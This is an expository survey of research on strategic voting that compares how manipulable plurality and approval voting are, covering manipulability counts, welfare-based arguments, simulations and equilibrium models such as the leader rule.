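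With three voters and three candidates, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings. Suppose ties under plurality go to the first candidate in alphabetical order. A lone voter can gain by switching their vote only if all three voters have different favourites, which happens in 48 combinations, with A winning the tie. B's supporter can gain by switching to C if they rank A last, and C's supporter can likewise switch to B. At least one of them ranks A last in 36 of the 48 combinations, so the index for plurality is 36/216, or about 17 percent.

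To make the same count for approval voting, the researcher first has to choose one sincere ballot for each voter.

A single voter's chance of changing the result approaches zero as the electorate grows, so studies of large elections usually examine manipulation by groups. Green-Armytage counted an election as manipulable if some group could replace the sincere winner with a candidate they all preferred, while everyone else voted sincerely. Sincere approval voters, in Weber's sense, approved every candidate they rated above average. A plurality election was manipulable if some challenger would win when everyone who preferred the challenger to the sincere winner voted for the challenger. The test for approval voting was the same, except that these voters approved only the challenger.

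Green-Armytage took preferences from three sources. The first was a spatial model, in which voters and candidates have random positions on political issues and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. The second was an impartial-culture model, in which each voter values each candidate at random. The third was the American National Election Studies, surveys in which people rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage used the ratings from 1968 to 2008 to create hypothetical contests among politicians rated in the same presidential election year, and included only respondents who gave every candidate in a contest a different rating.

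The table gives the percentage of the survey-based contests that a group could manipulate. The last two columns cover attempts in which approval voters only add the challenger to their ballots and only drop the sincere winner, respectively. These columns overlap because some contests can be manipulated either way.

| Candidates | Plurality | Approval | Approval: adding the challenger | Approval: dropping the winner |
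|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.9 | 57.8 | 21.9 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 78.6 | 33.2 | 69.2 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 45.5 | 79.4 |
| 6 | 69.6 | 88.2 | 55.4 | 82.7 |

Green-Armytage compared eight voting rules and found approval voting among the most vulnerable to manipulation by groups, along with the Borda count and two others, while plurality was in the middle. In the spatial model with 99 voters, four issues and three candidates, groups could manipulate approval voting 47.2 percent of the time and plurality 21.2 percent. The gap narrowed as the number of candidates grew, and with six the figures were 85.1 and 73.6 percent. Under impartial culture with 999 voters, groups could manipulate both rules practically every time, because the candidates' totals are so close that a small group can change the winner.

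Green-Armytage uses "compromising" for any attempt to elect a challenger by giving them more support. The term usually means abandoning a favourite, but here it also covers approval voters who add the challenger while keeping their favourite. Even on this broad definition, plurality was the most vulnerable of the eight rules to compromising in all three sets of preferences. In the spatial model, compromising could succeed under plurality in 20.2 percent of three-candidate elections and 72.4 percent of six-candidate elections, compared with 11.8 and 14.5 percent under approval voting. Approval voting's overall score is high mainly because voters can also withdraw support from the winner, which plurality voters who prefer the challenger can't do because they never supported the winner.

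A candidate with majority support can be vulnerable in this way. Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank A first and B second, 45 rank B first and A second, and everyone puts C last. If 20 of the A voters also approve B and 30 of the B voters also approve A, A wins by 85 to 65. If those 30 B voters stop approving A, B wins by 65 to 55. Under plurality, A has 55 votes and the voters who prefer B cannot change the result. A's supporters could restore A's win under approval voting by no longer approving B, but Green-Armytage's test does not include such responses.

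### What the counts depend on

With three candidates, every admissible approval ballot is sincere by the usual definition, so voters who add a challenger or drop the winner are still voting sincerely. Adding and dropping together were enough to manipulate 47.1 percent of the three-candidate spatial elections, and a group could manipulate only 47.2 percent by any means. Under plurality, every manipulation requires at least one voter to abandon their favourite.

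The ranking of the two rules therefore depends heavily on the definition of a sincere ballot. If sincere voters must approve exactly the above-average candidates, plurality looks much harder to manipulate. Under the usual definition, nearly all the cases of manipulation under approval voting in that three-candidate comparison disappear. Endriss's result implies that, under this definition, a single voter who knows the other ballots and faces a fair draw for ties never gains by voting insincerely. The first definition suits Niemi's worry that voters will calculate, while the usual one suits Brams and Fishburn's concern that voters should not have to abandon their favourite.

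The source of the preferences matters too. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, built 126,637 three-candidate contests from German surveys conducted between 1977 and 2008. Sincere voters under approval voting approved every candidate they rated at or above their own average. Groups of voters could manipulate approval voting in 28.1 percent of the contests and plurality in 22.5 percent. Plurality's advantage is therefore less than six percentage points, compared with 29 in the American data. The German contests included people who rated two politicians equally, which may explain part of the difference, since a voter who gives the three candidates only two distinct ratings has a dominant approval ballot.

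Other work also finds plurality less manipulable than approval voting. Green-Armytage cites a comparison by Nicolaus Tideman, based on 87 elections, in which approval voting was the most manipulable of seven rules. The results thus favor plurality fairly consistently when researchers give each voter one sincere approval ballot and count the elections whose outcome a group could change.

But these counts give equal weight to every opportunity for manipulation, including those that would need nearly all of a large group to cooperate and those that opponents could easily block. Green-Armytage and colleagues stress that the counts measure only whether manipulation is possible. They suggest that later studies could give less weight to strategies that need large groups, might backfire or are easy to counter. Under approval voting, a winner's supporters can often counter truncation by truncating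 as well, so accounting for such responses could change the comparison considerably.

Different measures also favour different rules. In *Susceptibility to manipulation*, Saari found that, in small groups choosing among three candidates, the Borda count was the least susceptible rule, and plurality and approval voting both compared badly with it. Laiho describes a measure by Gabriel Carroll based on the most a voter can expect to gain from strategy. Plurality did well on it, even against some rules that are harder to manipulate by other measures. Laiho also reports a 2025 study in which Wesley Holliday and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn to manipulate elections with varying amounts of information. After comparing these approaches, Laiho concluded that it is unreasonable to expect a definitive answer about which rule is least manipulable.

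### Comparing the rules case by case

Comparing the rules on each set of preferences separately avoids assumptions about how common different preferences are. Under this test, rule F is more manipulable than rule G if voters can manipulate F in every case where they can manipulate G, and in at least one case where they cannot. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed the test in 2013 for mechanisms that match people with places, such as schools.

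In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski applied this test to a family of rules called *k*-approval. Each voter must vote for exactly *k* candidates, so plurality is 1-approval. Under 2-approval, a sincere voter votes for their top two. Teplova and Ianovski proved that the test cannot order any two rules in the family, whatever the number of voters and candidates.

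Their proof uses two kinds of electorate, and small versions of both show why plurality and 2-approval cannot be ordered. In both, one voter tries to manipulate the outcome, and ties are broken in alphabetical order.

First, suppose all five voters rank the candidates B, A, C. Under plurality, B wins unanimously and nobody wants a different result. Under 2-approval, A and B tie with five votes each and A wins the tie-break. A voter who names B and C instead of B and A takes a vote away from A, and B wins.

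Now suppose two voters rank the candidates B, C, A, two rank them A, B, C, and one ranks them C, B, A. Under plurality, A and B tie with 2 votes each and A wins the tie-break, so C's supporter can gain by switching to B. Under 2-approval, B has 5 votes, C has 3 and A has 2, and no single voter can gain by voting differently.

Ordinary approval voting is outside this family because voters choose how many candidates to approve. But the same two examples apply to it if every voter likes their second choice enough to approve their top two. In the first electorate, a voter can elect B by no longer approving A. In the second, nobody can gain by changing their approval ballot. So this test cannot rank plurality and approval voting either, at least if sincere voters approve every above-average candidate.

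A researcher who says that one rule is more manipulable overall must therefore assume how common each kind of electorate is, and the test was meant to avoid such assumptions. Saari and Van Newenhizen, who had no wish to defend approval voting, conceded in a footnote to their 1988 article that the right assumptions can make any rule look strategically the best.

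## The case that manipulation should be judged by its outcomes

Some scholars think strategic voting is not wrong in itself and should be judged by whether it produces better or worse winners. Counts of manipulable elections, by contrast, treat every chance to manipulate as a fault in the voting rule. Wilson (2013), in *Welfare implications of strategic voting*, wrote that looking only at how easily voters can manipulate a rule "misses the point". If ease of manipulation were all that mattered, a dictatorship would be the best rule.

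### Whether strategic voting is dishonest

*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) answers the common complaint that strategic voters misrepresent what they want. Its example is the 2000 U.S. presidential election, in which some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep out George W. Bush. These voters wanted Gore to win, given that Nader could not. Someone who buys beer because they can't afford champagne is not lying about which drink they prefer, and Dowding and van Hees saw the vote for Gore the same way. They called it sincere manipulation, although by the usual definition any plurality vote for someone other than the voter's favourite is insincere.

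They reserved the term "insincere manipulation" for supporting one option in order to elect another. Suppose four people are choosing between the status quo and two proposals, P and Q. The status quo stays unless one proposal gets more votes than any other option. Two people vote for Q, one votes for P and one votes for the status quo, so Q wins. The supporter of the status quo can preserve it by voting for P instead, because P and Q then tie with two votes each.

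Dowding and van Hees proved that plurality never makes this kind of trick necessary. If a group can elect a candidate by any combination of votes, it can also do so by having all its members vote for that candidate. They concluded that anyone who cares only about sincerity has a strong argument for plurality. Their theorem covers only rules with ranked ballots, but the same reasoning works for approval voting. If a group can elect a candidate by any combination of approval ballots, it can also do so by approving only that candidate, since this gives the candidate the most votes the group can provide and gives nobody else any. The argument therefore defends approval voting as much as plurality.

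### Whether it is fair

Other objections concern the effects of strategic voting on the electorate. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, complained that it turns an election into a "game of skill" and hides what the voters really want. Mark Satterthwaite listed five problems in his 1973 doctoral thesis: skilled voters gain an advantage, people waste effort finding out what others want, they have reason to hide their own preferences, the votes of elected representatives no longer show what they believe, and results become harder to predict.

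Dowding and van Hees replied that most of these problems come from unequal information, and that the chance to vote strategically gives people a reason to become informed. To vote strategically, people must understand the rule, know their own full ranking and have some idea of what others want, all of which a democracy should encourage. They also pointed out that voters can be deceived even when the rule can't be manipulated. In a two-candidate race, Bush supporters could pretend to support Gore so that Gore's real supporters think the race is safe and stay at home. Dowding and van Hees thought that constituents need to know how their representatives vote, whatever the representatives' private opinions. They considered unpredictability perhaps the strongest of the five objections, and accepted that manipulation could do great harm in some cases.

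Their answer on unequal skill is the least convincing. Laiho objects that people with more time and resources find it easier to learn, so the inequality remains, and cites British evidence that richer and older voters have an advantage in strategic voting. The Munk School's *New study by Peter Loewen* (2021) summarises research showing that better educated and richer voters in Canada tend to vote more strategically. Both countries elect their parliaments by plurality, so this is a drawback of plurality as people already use it.

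Counts of manipulable elections don't measure the harm that manipulation causes. Laiho reports that Wollesen (2025), in *Descriptive assumptions and normative justifications in social choice theory*, argues that a measure of manipulability should reflect whatever makes manipulation bad. If the worry is that some voters manipulate more skilfully than others, a researcher needs to know who manipulates and who loses as a result.

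In *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) calculated how many voters can gain or lose from tactical voting when no group of voters could change its votes to the benefit of all its members. In a large three-candidate plurality election, if such a voting pattern elects someone other than the sincere winner, between half and two-thirds of voters prefer the new winner. A majority who preferred the sincere winner could restore that result by voting together, so at least half must prefer the new winner. The share cannot exceed two-thirds because the sincere winner was the favourite of at least a third of voters.

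These limits apply only if groups can coordinate perfectly. They also count people without considering how much each one gains or loses.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose 100 voters value three candidates as follows.

| Voters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 35 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total value** | **553** | **618** | **250** |

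A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 53 to 47 and C by 75 to 25, but B has the largest total payoff. The 13 C supporters who prefer A to B hardly care which of the two wins, while the 12 who prefer B care a great deal. The total payoff if A wins is about 89 percent of what it would be if B won.

In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) mainly measures how often the candidate with the largest payoff total wins, which he calls utilitarian efficiency. Electing A counts as a failure by this measure, however close the totals are, but as a success by Condorcet efficiency, which Lehtinen also reports. Bassi's experiment uses both Condorcet efficiency and the sum of the subjects' payoffs.

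*Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) uses three measures that depend only on how voters rank the winner. With three candidates, the winner gets 2 points from each voter who ranks them first, 1 from each who ranks them second and 0 from the rest. Borda welfare is the winner's total as a percentage of the maximum, which here is 64% for A and 61% for B. Rawls welfare is the number of points from the least satisfied voter, and Nash welfare is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* voters' points. Both are 0 for all three candidates because each candidate is some voter's last choice.

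### How a strategic vote can show strength of preference

If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, A wins with 40 votes to B's 35 and C's 25. These ballots don't show how much C's supporters care about the choice between A and B. Strategic voting can reveal this, because a C supporter with a strong preference between A and B has more reason to vote for one of them instead of C.

Lehtinen's simulated voters decide by calculating expected gains. For a C supporter, the expected gain from a vote for B is

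*p*<sub>BC</sub>(*u*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>C</sub>) + *p*<sub>AB</sub>(*u*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>A</sub>),

where *u* is the value the voter places on a candidate's victory and *p* is the relative likelihood that two candidates are in a close race for first place. Under approval voting, the voter approves every candidate whose expected gain is positive. Under plurality, the voter chooses the candidate with the highest expected gain.

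The table assumes that the two close races involving C are equally likely. It shows how many times as likely a close race between A and B must be before a C supporter votes for their second choice.

| Value of second choice | To switch under plurality | To add it under approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | More than 1.33 times | More than 0.11 times |
| 5 | More than 4 times | More than 1 time |
| 1 | More than 28 times | More than 9 times |

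Suppose a close race between A and B is 8 times as likely. Under plurality, the 12 C supporters who value B at 9 switch to B, and the 13 who value A at 1 stay with C. B then wins with 47 votes to A's 40 and C's 13. Strategic voting has replaced A, the Condorcet winner, with B, the candidate with the largest payoff total. Under approval voting, B wins by 47 to 40 whether voters are strategic or approve every candidate they value above average.

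The effect disappears if voters are too sure that C will lose. Under approval voting, once a close race between A and B is more than 9 times as likely as one between C and either of them, all the C supporters also approve their second choice, however little they like it, and A wins by 53 to 47. Under plurality, they all switch to their second choice once the ratio exceeds 28, with the same result. The votes then show only which of A and B each voter prefers.

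### Lehtinen's simulations

Lehtinen used this model to simulate elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates, X, Y and Z. He ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. Each voter's values came from three random numbers between 0 and 1, and all six rankings of the candidates were equally likely.

In some simulations, Lehtinen also made X a popular second choice and Y an unpopular one. At the strongest setting, voters who ranked X second placed it, on average, three-quarters of the way up from their last choice to their favourite, while those who ranked Y second placed it only a quarter of the way up. Each candidate was still the favourite of about a third of the voters, but X almost always had the largest total payoff.

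Voters saw the vote shares that sincere voting would produce, plus a random error whose standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. True shares typically differed from a third by only about one point, so the larger errors could easily hide who was ahead. Voters thought a close race between two candidates was more likely when both were closer to the apparent leader. They assumed everyone else would vote sincerely.

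Under sincere plurality voting, X won only about a third of the elections at the strongest setting, because the ballots recorded nothing except first choices. Ianovski and colleagues report that strategic voting raised utilitarian efficiency from about 35 percent to as much as 95 percent. Under approval voting, efficiency was high whether or not voters were strategic, and often close to 100 percent.

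Lehtinen explains these results by what he calls counterbalancing, in which a candidate whom many voters like as a second choice gains many strategic votes and loses few. In one set of approval elections, about 87 percent of the voters who ranked X second approved X. The corresponding figures were 50 percent for Z and 12 percent for Y.

Plurality's results depended more on what voters knew about each other, and approval voting's advantage was largest when they knew least. At first, plurality voters had information only about first choices. Some gave up on a favourite they thought had no chance and voted for a candidate they liked barely more than their last choice. Lehtinen thought this unrealistic, so he let voters see some information about strength of preference and ruled out strategic votes for a second choice less than a fifth of the way up the voter's scale. Both rules then had very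 high utilitarian efficiency, with approval voting slightly ahead. Without the information about strength of preference, plurality remained clearly worse even with the one-fifth limit.

Strategic voting usually lowered Condorcet efficiency, as in the 100-voter example. Lehtinen argued that the candidate with the largest payoff total should win even when another candidate is the Condorcet winner, because voters' behaviour shows that strength of preference matters to them. The main objection is that nobody can observe how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Lehtinen responded by stretching some voters' payoff scales and shrinking others'. The efficiencies changed somewhat, but strategic behaviour remained relatively beneficial. The result therefore does not depend on one particular comparison between people, though this doesn't settle whether such comparisons make sense.

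Other simulations have found smaller or different effects. In Wilson's unfinished work, where all voters were strategic, every kind of strategic behaviour considered lowered total welfare at least slightly compared with sincere voting. Those simulations drew preferences at random, without the broadly popular second choice that produced the largest gains in Lehtinen's simulations. But Laiho reports that Kavner and Xia also used random preferences and found a positive average effect under plurality when voters took turns to revise their votes. The benefit therefore depends on voters' strategies as well as their preferences.

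### When only some voters are strategic

Lehtinen returned to the fairness objection in his 2010 study, in which some voters were strategic and others sincere. He had expected approval voting to perform well with this mixture, since it produced good results when everyone behaved the same way. It did perform well when each voter had an even chance of being strategic. But when strategic behaviour depended on which candidates voters preferred, approval voting was much more sensitive to the mixture than plurality was.

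Suppose X gives voters the highest total payoff and only Z's supporters are strategic. Under plurality, those whose second choice is X often switch to X, which raises utilitarian efficiency. Under approval voting, Z's supporters withhold many of the approvals they would sincerely give X, while other voters still approve Z whenever they like Z enough, so Z nearly always wins. Z's supporters then gain at the expense of the electorate as a whole, and they would have no reason to stop if they learned that everyone else was sincere.

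Plurality can also produce bad results when only one group is strategic, but that group mostly harms itself. If only X's supporters are strategic, some of them abandon X because they wrongly think X is losing, and X can lose the election as a result. Once they understood what was happening, they would do better to vote sincerely again.

Lehtinen concluded that the worry about unequal manipulation was an argument against approval voting. When he picked two of the six rankings at random and made only the voters with those rankings strategic, plurality did somewhat better. He added that there may be no particular reason to expect strategic behaviour to follow preferences in this way, but the British and Canadian evidence gives some reason. If richer voters are more strategic and also tend to support the same candidates, one side will have more strategic voters than the other. Lehtinen's simulations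 cover this difference in willingness to strategise but not differences in skill, because his strategic voters all use the same method and have equally reliable information.

### One manipulator on a small panel

Ianovski and colleagues studied small groups, such as judging panels, in which one voter knows all the other ballots and casts the one that gets them the best result. In most of their simulations, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 candidates. They compared 15 voting rules and ran 10,000 elections for each combination of rule, number of candidates and source of preferences, first with everyone voting sincerely and then with one manipulator.

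Manipulation usually lowered welfare. Plurality was one of the few rules under which it often raised welfare, but plurality still "consistently ranks as the worst rule in terms of welfare". A plurality ballot records only the voter's first choice. With ten voters and many candidates, someone can win with two or three votes even if most of the other voters rank them near the bottom. One strategic vote may improve such a result but still leave it poor.

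Plurality did well when voters largely agreed. In one set of simulations, each voter's ranking was a slightly altered copy of a single correct ranking, and plurality was among the best rules on two of the three measures. It also did well with rankings by figure-skating judges, where one candidate was clearly best and a lone manipulator had little power to defeat that candidate.

The study's approval rules belong to the *k*-approval family, so every voter must approve the same number of candidates. The rule that requires voters to approve half the candidates did extremely well when voters and candidates had positions on political issues and voters preferred the nearest candidates. This was because candidates near the centre were in the top half of most rankings. In real approval voting, each voter chooses how many candidates to approve. Lehtinen's approval voters use that freedom to show how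 strongly they feel, but the study doesn't test it. Its three measures also couldn't detect any benefit from showing strength of feeling, because they count a narrow preference and an overwhelming one the same whenever the rankings are the same.

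## What happens when everyone votes strategically

A voter who knows all the other ballots can find a best response by counting. When everyone votes strategically, each voter has to guess how the others will vote, and those votes depend on guesses too. Game theorists usually handle this circularity by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots in which no voter could get a better result by changing only their own. But as Laslier and Sanver point out, no single voter can change the winner once a candidate leads by more than two votes, so almost any set of ballots with a clear winner is an equilibrium, even a unanimous vote for the candidate everyone likes least.

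In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) proposed a stricter test for equilibrium. Voters hold beliefs about which pairs of candidates might be in a close race for first place, and each voter casts the best ballot given those beliefs. In a voting equilibrium, the resulting vote totals are consistent with the beliefs. An equilibrium always exists, but the possible equilibria can differ greatly between voting rules.

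### Beliefs about close races

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, applied the theory to a divided majority. Myerson and Weber were among the co-authors. They assumed that voters consider near-ties between two candidates much more likely than near-ties among three, and that voters want the highest expected payoff. Voters then choose their ballots by the same expected-gain calculation as Lehtinen's simulated voters. For any number of candidates, the gain from giving candidate *i* a vote is proportional to

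Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*u*<sub>*i*</sub> − *u*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where *u* is again the voter's payoff and *p* the likelihood of a close race for first place. Lehtinen's voters expect everyone else to vote sincerely, whereas here the beliefs have to fit the strategic votes that people actually cast.

The electorate has 14 voters, and the table shows what each of them earns, in dollars.

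| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Orange voters | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 Green voters | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| 6 Blue voters | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| **Total for all 14** | **14.80** | **14.80** | **13.80** |

Orange and Green each beat Blue by 8 to 6, so Blue is the Condorcet loser. Orange and Green tie because the Blue voters don't care which of them wins, so there is no Condorcet winner. A Blue victory costs the electorate one dollar in total, so its payoff efficiency is still about 93 percent.

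Blue voters do best to vote for Blue alone under either rule. For an Orange voter, the expected gains are

- from a vote for Orange: 0.40*p*<sub>OG</sub> + 1.30*p*<sub>OB</sub>
- from a vote for Green: 0.90*p*<sub>GB</sub> − 0.40*p*<sub>OG</sub>

A vote for Blue can only hurt an Orange voter. The formulas for a Green voter are the same with Orange and Green swapped.

### The plurality equilibria

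Suppose everyone votes for their favourite, giving Blue 6 votes and Orange and Green 4 each. A close race for first place would then almost certainly involve Blue. If Orange and Green are equally likely to be the challenger, an Orange voter expects to gain 0.65 from voting for Orange and 0.45 from voting for Green. The same is true of Green voters, with the two candidates swapped. Nobody therefore wants to switch, the totals match what voters expected, and Blue wins despite being the Condorcet loser.

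This equilibrium can hold despite some imbalance between the challengers. A Green voter switches to Orange only if 0.90*p*<sub>OB</sub> exceeds 1.30*p*<sub>GB</sub>. Leaving aside Orange–Green races, the voter must therefore believe that a close race has more than a 13/22 chance, or about 59 percent, of being between Orange and Blue.

If voters are surer than that, all four Green voters choose Orange, and Orange beats Blue by 8 to 6. Green has no votes and no chance of a close race, so a Green voter who went back to Green would only help Blue. This is the second equilibrium. In the third, all the Orange voters choose Green, and Green beats Blue by 8 to 6. Both fit Duverger's law, the generalisation that plurality voting favours a two-party system. A two-way race between Orange and Green is not an equilibrium, because the Blue voters would keep voting for Blue.

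The eight majority voters are better off in either of the coordinated equilibria, but they have to agree on which one. Myatt (2007) objected in *Theory of Strategic Voting* that full coordination depends critically on the assumption that the electoral situation is common knowledge. A Green voter who suspects that other Green voters have heard different news about the race has less reason to switch.

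### The approval equilibria

Under approval voting, Orange voters always approve Orange and never Blue. They also approve Green if 0.90*p*<sub>GB</sub> is greater than 0.40*p*<sub>OG</sub>, that is, if a close race between Green and Blue is more than 4/9 as likely as one between Orange and Green.

Suppose voters expect Orange to come first, Blue second and Green third. The most likely close race is between Orange and Blue, so Green voters approve Orange as well as Green. Orange voters don't approve Green, because a close race involving Green is more likely to be against Orange, the leader, than against Blue. Orange gets 8 votes, Blue 6 and Green 4, in the order that voters expected. In a matching equilibrium, Green wins with 8 votes and Orange gets 4. The winner gets 8 votes, as under plurality, but the losing majority candidate keeps the votes of all 4 of their own supporters.

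In the remaining equilibrium, the majority voters are indifferent about adding their second choice. For Orange voters this requires *p*<sub>GB</sub> = (4/9)*p*<sub>OG</sub>, and for Green voters *p*<sub>OB</sub> = (4/9)*p*<sub>OG</sub>. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, *p*<sub>OG</sub> must be 9/17 and the other two 4/17 each. All three races can be this likely only if the three totals are close. In a large electorate with the same proportions, about half of each majority camp would approve both Orange and Green, which brings the two level with Blue. If more of them approved only their favorite, Blue would become a bigger threat and approving both would be better for them, while the reverse would hold if fewer did.

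In this three-way election, Blue is in 8/17 of the close races, while Orange and Green are each in 13/17. The equilibrium for 14 voters can also be calculated directly. If every Orange and Green voter approves their second choice with the same probability, they are indifferent between approving it and not when that probability is about 65 percent. Blue then wins about 8 percent of the time, with ties divided equally among the tied candidates.

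Approval voting has no equilibrium in which Blue is the clear winner. If voters expected Blue to lead, all the Orange and Green voters would approve both Orange and Green, giving each of those candidates 8 votes to Blue's 6.

### The leader rule

With many candidates, the formula looks too complicated for real voters to use. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) showed that it can reduce to a simple rule, later the subject of *The Leader Rule* (2009). A voter only needs to know which candidates are likely to come first and second. They approve everyone they prefer to the expected leader, and they approve the leader too if they prefer the leader to the expected runner-up. They approve nobody else. The resulting ballot is always sincere and doesn't depend on how strong the voter's preferences are.

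Laslier derived the rule for a very large electorate in which each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded, independently of the others. He called this a "Florida tremble", after the disputed count in the 2000 U.S. presidential election. He also assumed that no two candidates have the same expected total and that no voter is indifferent between two candidates. As the electorate grows, three-way near-ties become negligibly likely compared with two-way ones. For any candidate other than the leader, a close race with the leader also becomes overwhelmingly more likely than a close race with anyone else, so a voter approves that candidate only if they prefer them to the leader. The leader's most likely close race is with the runner-up, so a voter approves the leader only if they prefer the leader to the runner-up.

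The earlier nine-voter election, scaled up a thousand times, illustrates the rule. Now 3,000 voters rank the candidates A, B, C and 2,000 rank them B, A, C. Of C's 4,000 supporters, who were indifferent between A and B in the earlier example, 3,000 now rank A second and 1,000 rank B second. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 6,000 to 3,000 and C by 5,000 to 4,000.

| What voters expect | A | B | C | Do the totals confirm it? |
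|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, C second | 5,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| A first, B second | 6,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | No, C is second |
| B first, C second | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | No, A is first |
| B first, A second | 6,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | No, A is first |
| C first, A or B second | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | No, C is last |

Only one set of expectations is an equilibrium, and A wins under it. More generally, the leader in any equilibrium without ties must be the Condorcet winner. Under the leader rule, every voter approves either the leader or the runner-up but not both, so more than half approve the leader and less than half approve the runner-up. Each of the other candidates gets the votes of exactly those who prefer them to the leader, and by assumption finishes behind the runner-up. Therefore no candidate has a majority against the leader. Laslier also proved that if there is a Condorcet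 winner with a single strongest rival, this equilibrium exists and is the only one. If there is no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium involves a tie in the expected totals, and the rule no longer gives a full answer.

The assumption that nobody is indifferent matters. If all 4,000 C supporters are indifferent between A and B, as in the original nine-voter election, and voters expect B first and C second, the totals are 3,000 for A, 5,000 for B and 4,000 for C. B wins as expected, although more voters prefer A to B than B to A. Only the C supporters could have punished the majority for settling on B, and they have no reason to. The electorate of Forsythe and colleagues also has indifferent voters, which is why approval voting can settle on either Orange or Green there.

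### Counterexamples with three voters

Small electorates can behave differently. In *Approval Voting: Three Examples* (2006), De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier constructed a three-voter election in which the Condorcet winner gets no votes.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

With three voters, D beats each of A, B and C by 2 to 1 in head-to-head votes. But if each voter approves only their favourite, A, B and C tie with one vote each. Breaking that tie at random is worth about 3.67 to every voter, while a certain win for D is worth only 3. No voter gains by also approving D, because that creates a four-way tie worth 3.5. These ballots are also the only ones left after dominated ballots are repeatedly eliminated.

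The example counts against approval voting on Condorcet efficiency but not on payoff efficiency. A win for D gives the voters a total payoff of 9, compared with 11 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C, and all three voters prefer the gamble to the compromise.

Laslier and Sanver report that a Condorcet winner can win in an equilibrium that no group of voters would want to upset. This example also limits that result, because their argument works when a group is trying to elect another candidate outright. Here, even if all three voters approve D, they can all gain by withdrawing their approval together and producing the three-way tie.

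Another of the three examples has an equilibrium in which a voter's only best response is insincere. Voter 1 values A at 1,000, B at 867, C at 866 and D at 0, and approves A and C but not B, despite preferring B to C. Voter 2 always approves B and adds A three-quarters of the time, while voter 3 always approves D and adds C three-quarters of the time. B is the Condorcet winner but wins with probability only 1/64, while C, the Condorcet loser, wins with probability 31/64. Under plurality with the same preferences, B winning with certainty is the only outcome that passes the paper's stability test, which requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the voters.

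Endriss's guarantee of a sincere best response does not apply to voter 1, because it assumes that the voter knows the other ballots, and here the other two voters are randomising. The equilibrium persists under small changes in the payoffs, and De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier extended the example to any odd number of voters. But voter 1 gains very little by being insincere. The ballot for A and C is worth 917.39 on average, compared with 917.01 for the sincere ballot for A alone. A voter who took any satisfaction in voting honestly would probably choose the sincere ballot.

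### A majority's favourite who loses

Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet consistency of approval voting*, found that even in a large electorate, approval voting can have an equilibrium in which a candidate loses despite being the first choice of more than half the voters. He used Myerson's model of large elections, in which the number of voters is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution.

Durand, Macé and Núñez later worked out the exact conditions for this type of equilibrium in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games* (2019), and the following electorate meets those conditions.

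| Share of voters | Ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | C, A, B | A and C |
| 1% | C, B, A | B and C |
| 30% | B, A, C | B |
| 19% | A first | A |

C is the favourite of 51 percent of voters, but A wins with approval from 69 percent, compared with 51 percent for C and 31 percent for B. Nearly all of C's supporters also approve A because they believe any close race would most likely be between A and B.

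This belief is correct in this model, even though B is in last place. Half the voters approve both A and C, so their ballots do not affect the gap between those two, however many of them turn out. That gap depends on the 19 percent who approve A without C and the 1 percent who approve C without A, and a tie would require turnout in these groups to be far out of proportion to their sizes. A tie between A and B would require a smaller departure from the expected turnout. In an electorate of *n* voters, the chance of a tie between A and B shrinks roughly like *e*<sup>−0.075*n*</sup>, and the chance of one between A and C like *e*<sup>−0.113*n*</sup>. With a thousand voters, both chances are too small for anyone to learn from experience which is larger.

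The leader rule does not allow for this, because it treats the errors in different candidates' totals as independent. Durand and colleagues proved that every stable equilibrium in the Poisson model with three candidates violates the leader rule's assumptions about close races. Laslier himself had noted that uncertainty about who votes would make the errors correlated. Since campaigns usually know less about turnout than about the accuracy of the count, this is a real weakness in the rule's foundations. However, "compare each candidate with the front-runner" may still describe voters' behavior well.

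Plurality can fail in the same electorate. If everyone believes that only A and B have a chance, A beats B by 69 to 31 and C gets no votes. In both cases, C's supporters could together elect C by voting only for C, but no single supporter could do it.

### How often the bad equilibria arise

Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, estimated how common such failures are in three-candidate elections. They proved that if each of the six possible rankings has some supporters and there is a Condorcet winner, approval voting has an equilibrium that elects that candidate. Plurality does too, but it almost always also has at least one equilibrium that elects someone else, because nearly any pair of candidates can become the two that voters take seriously.

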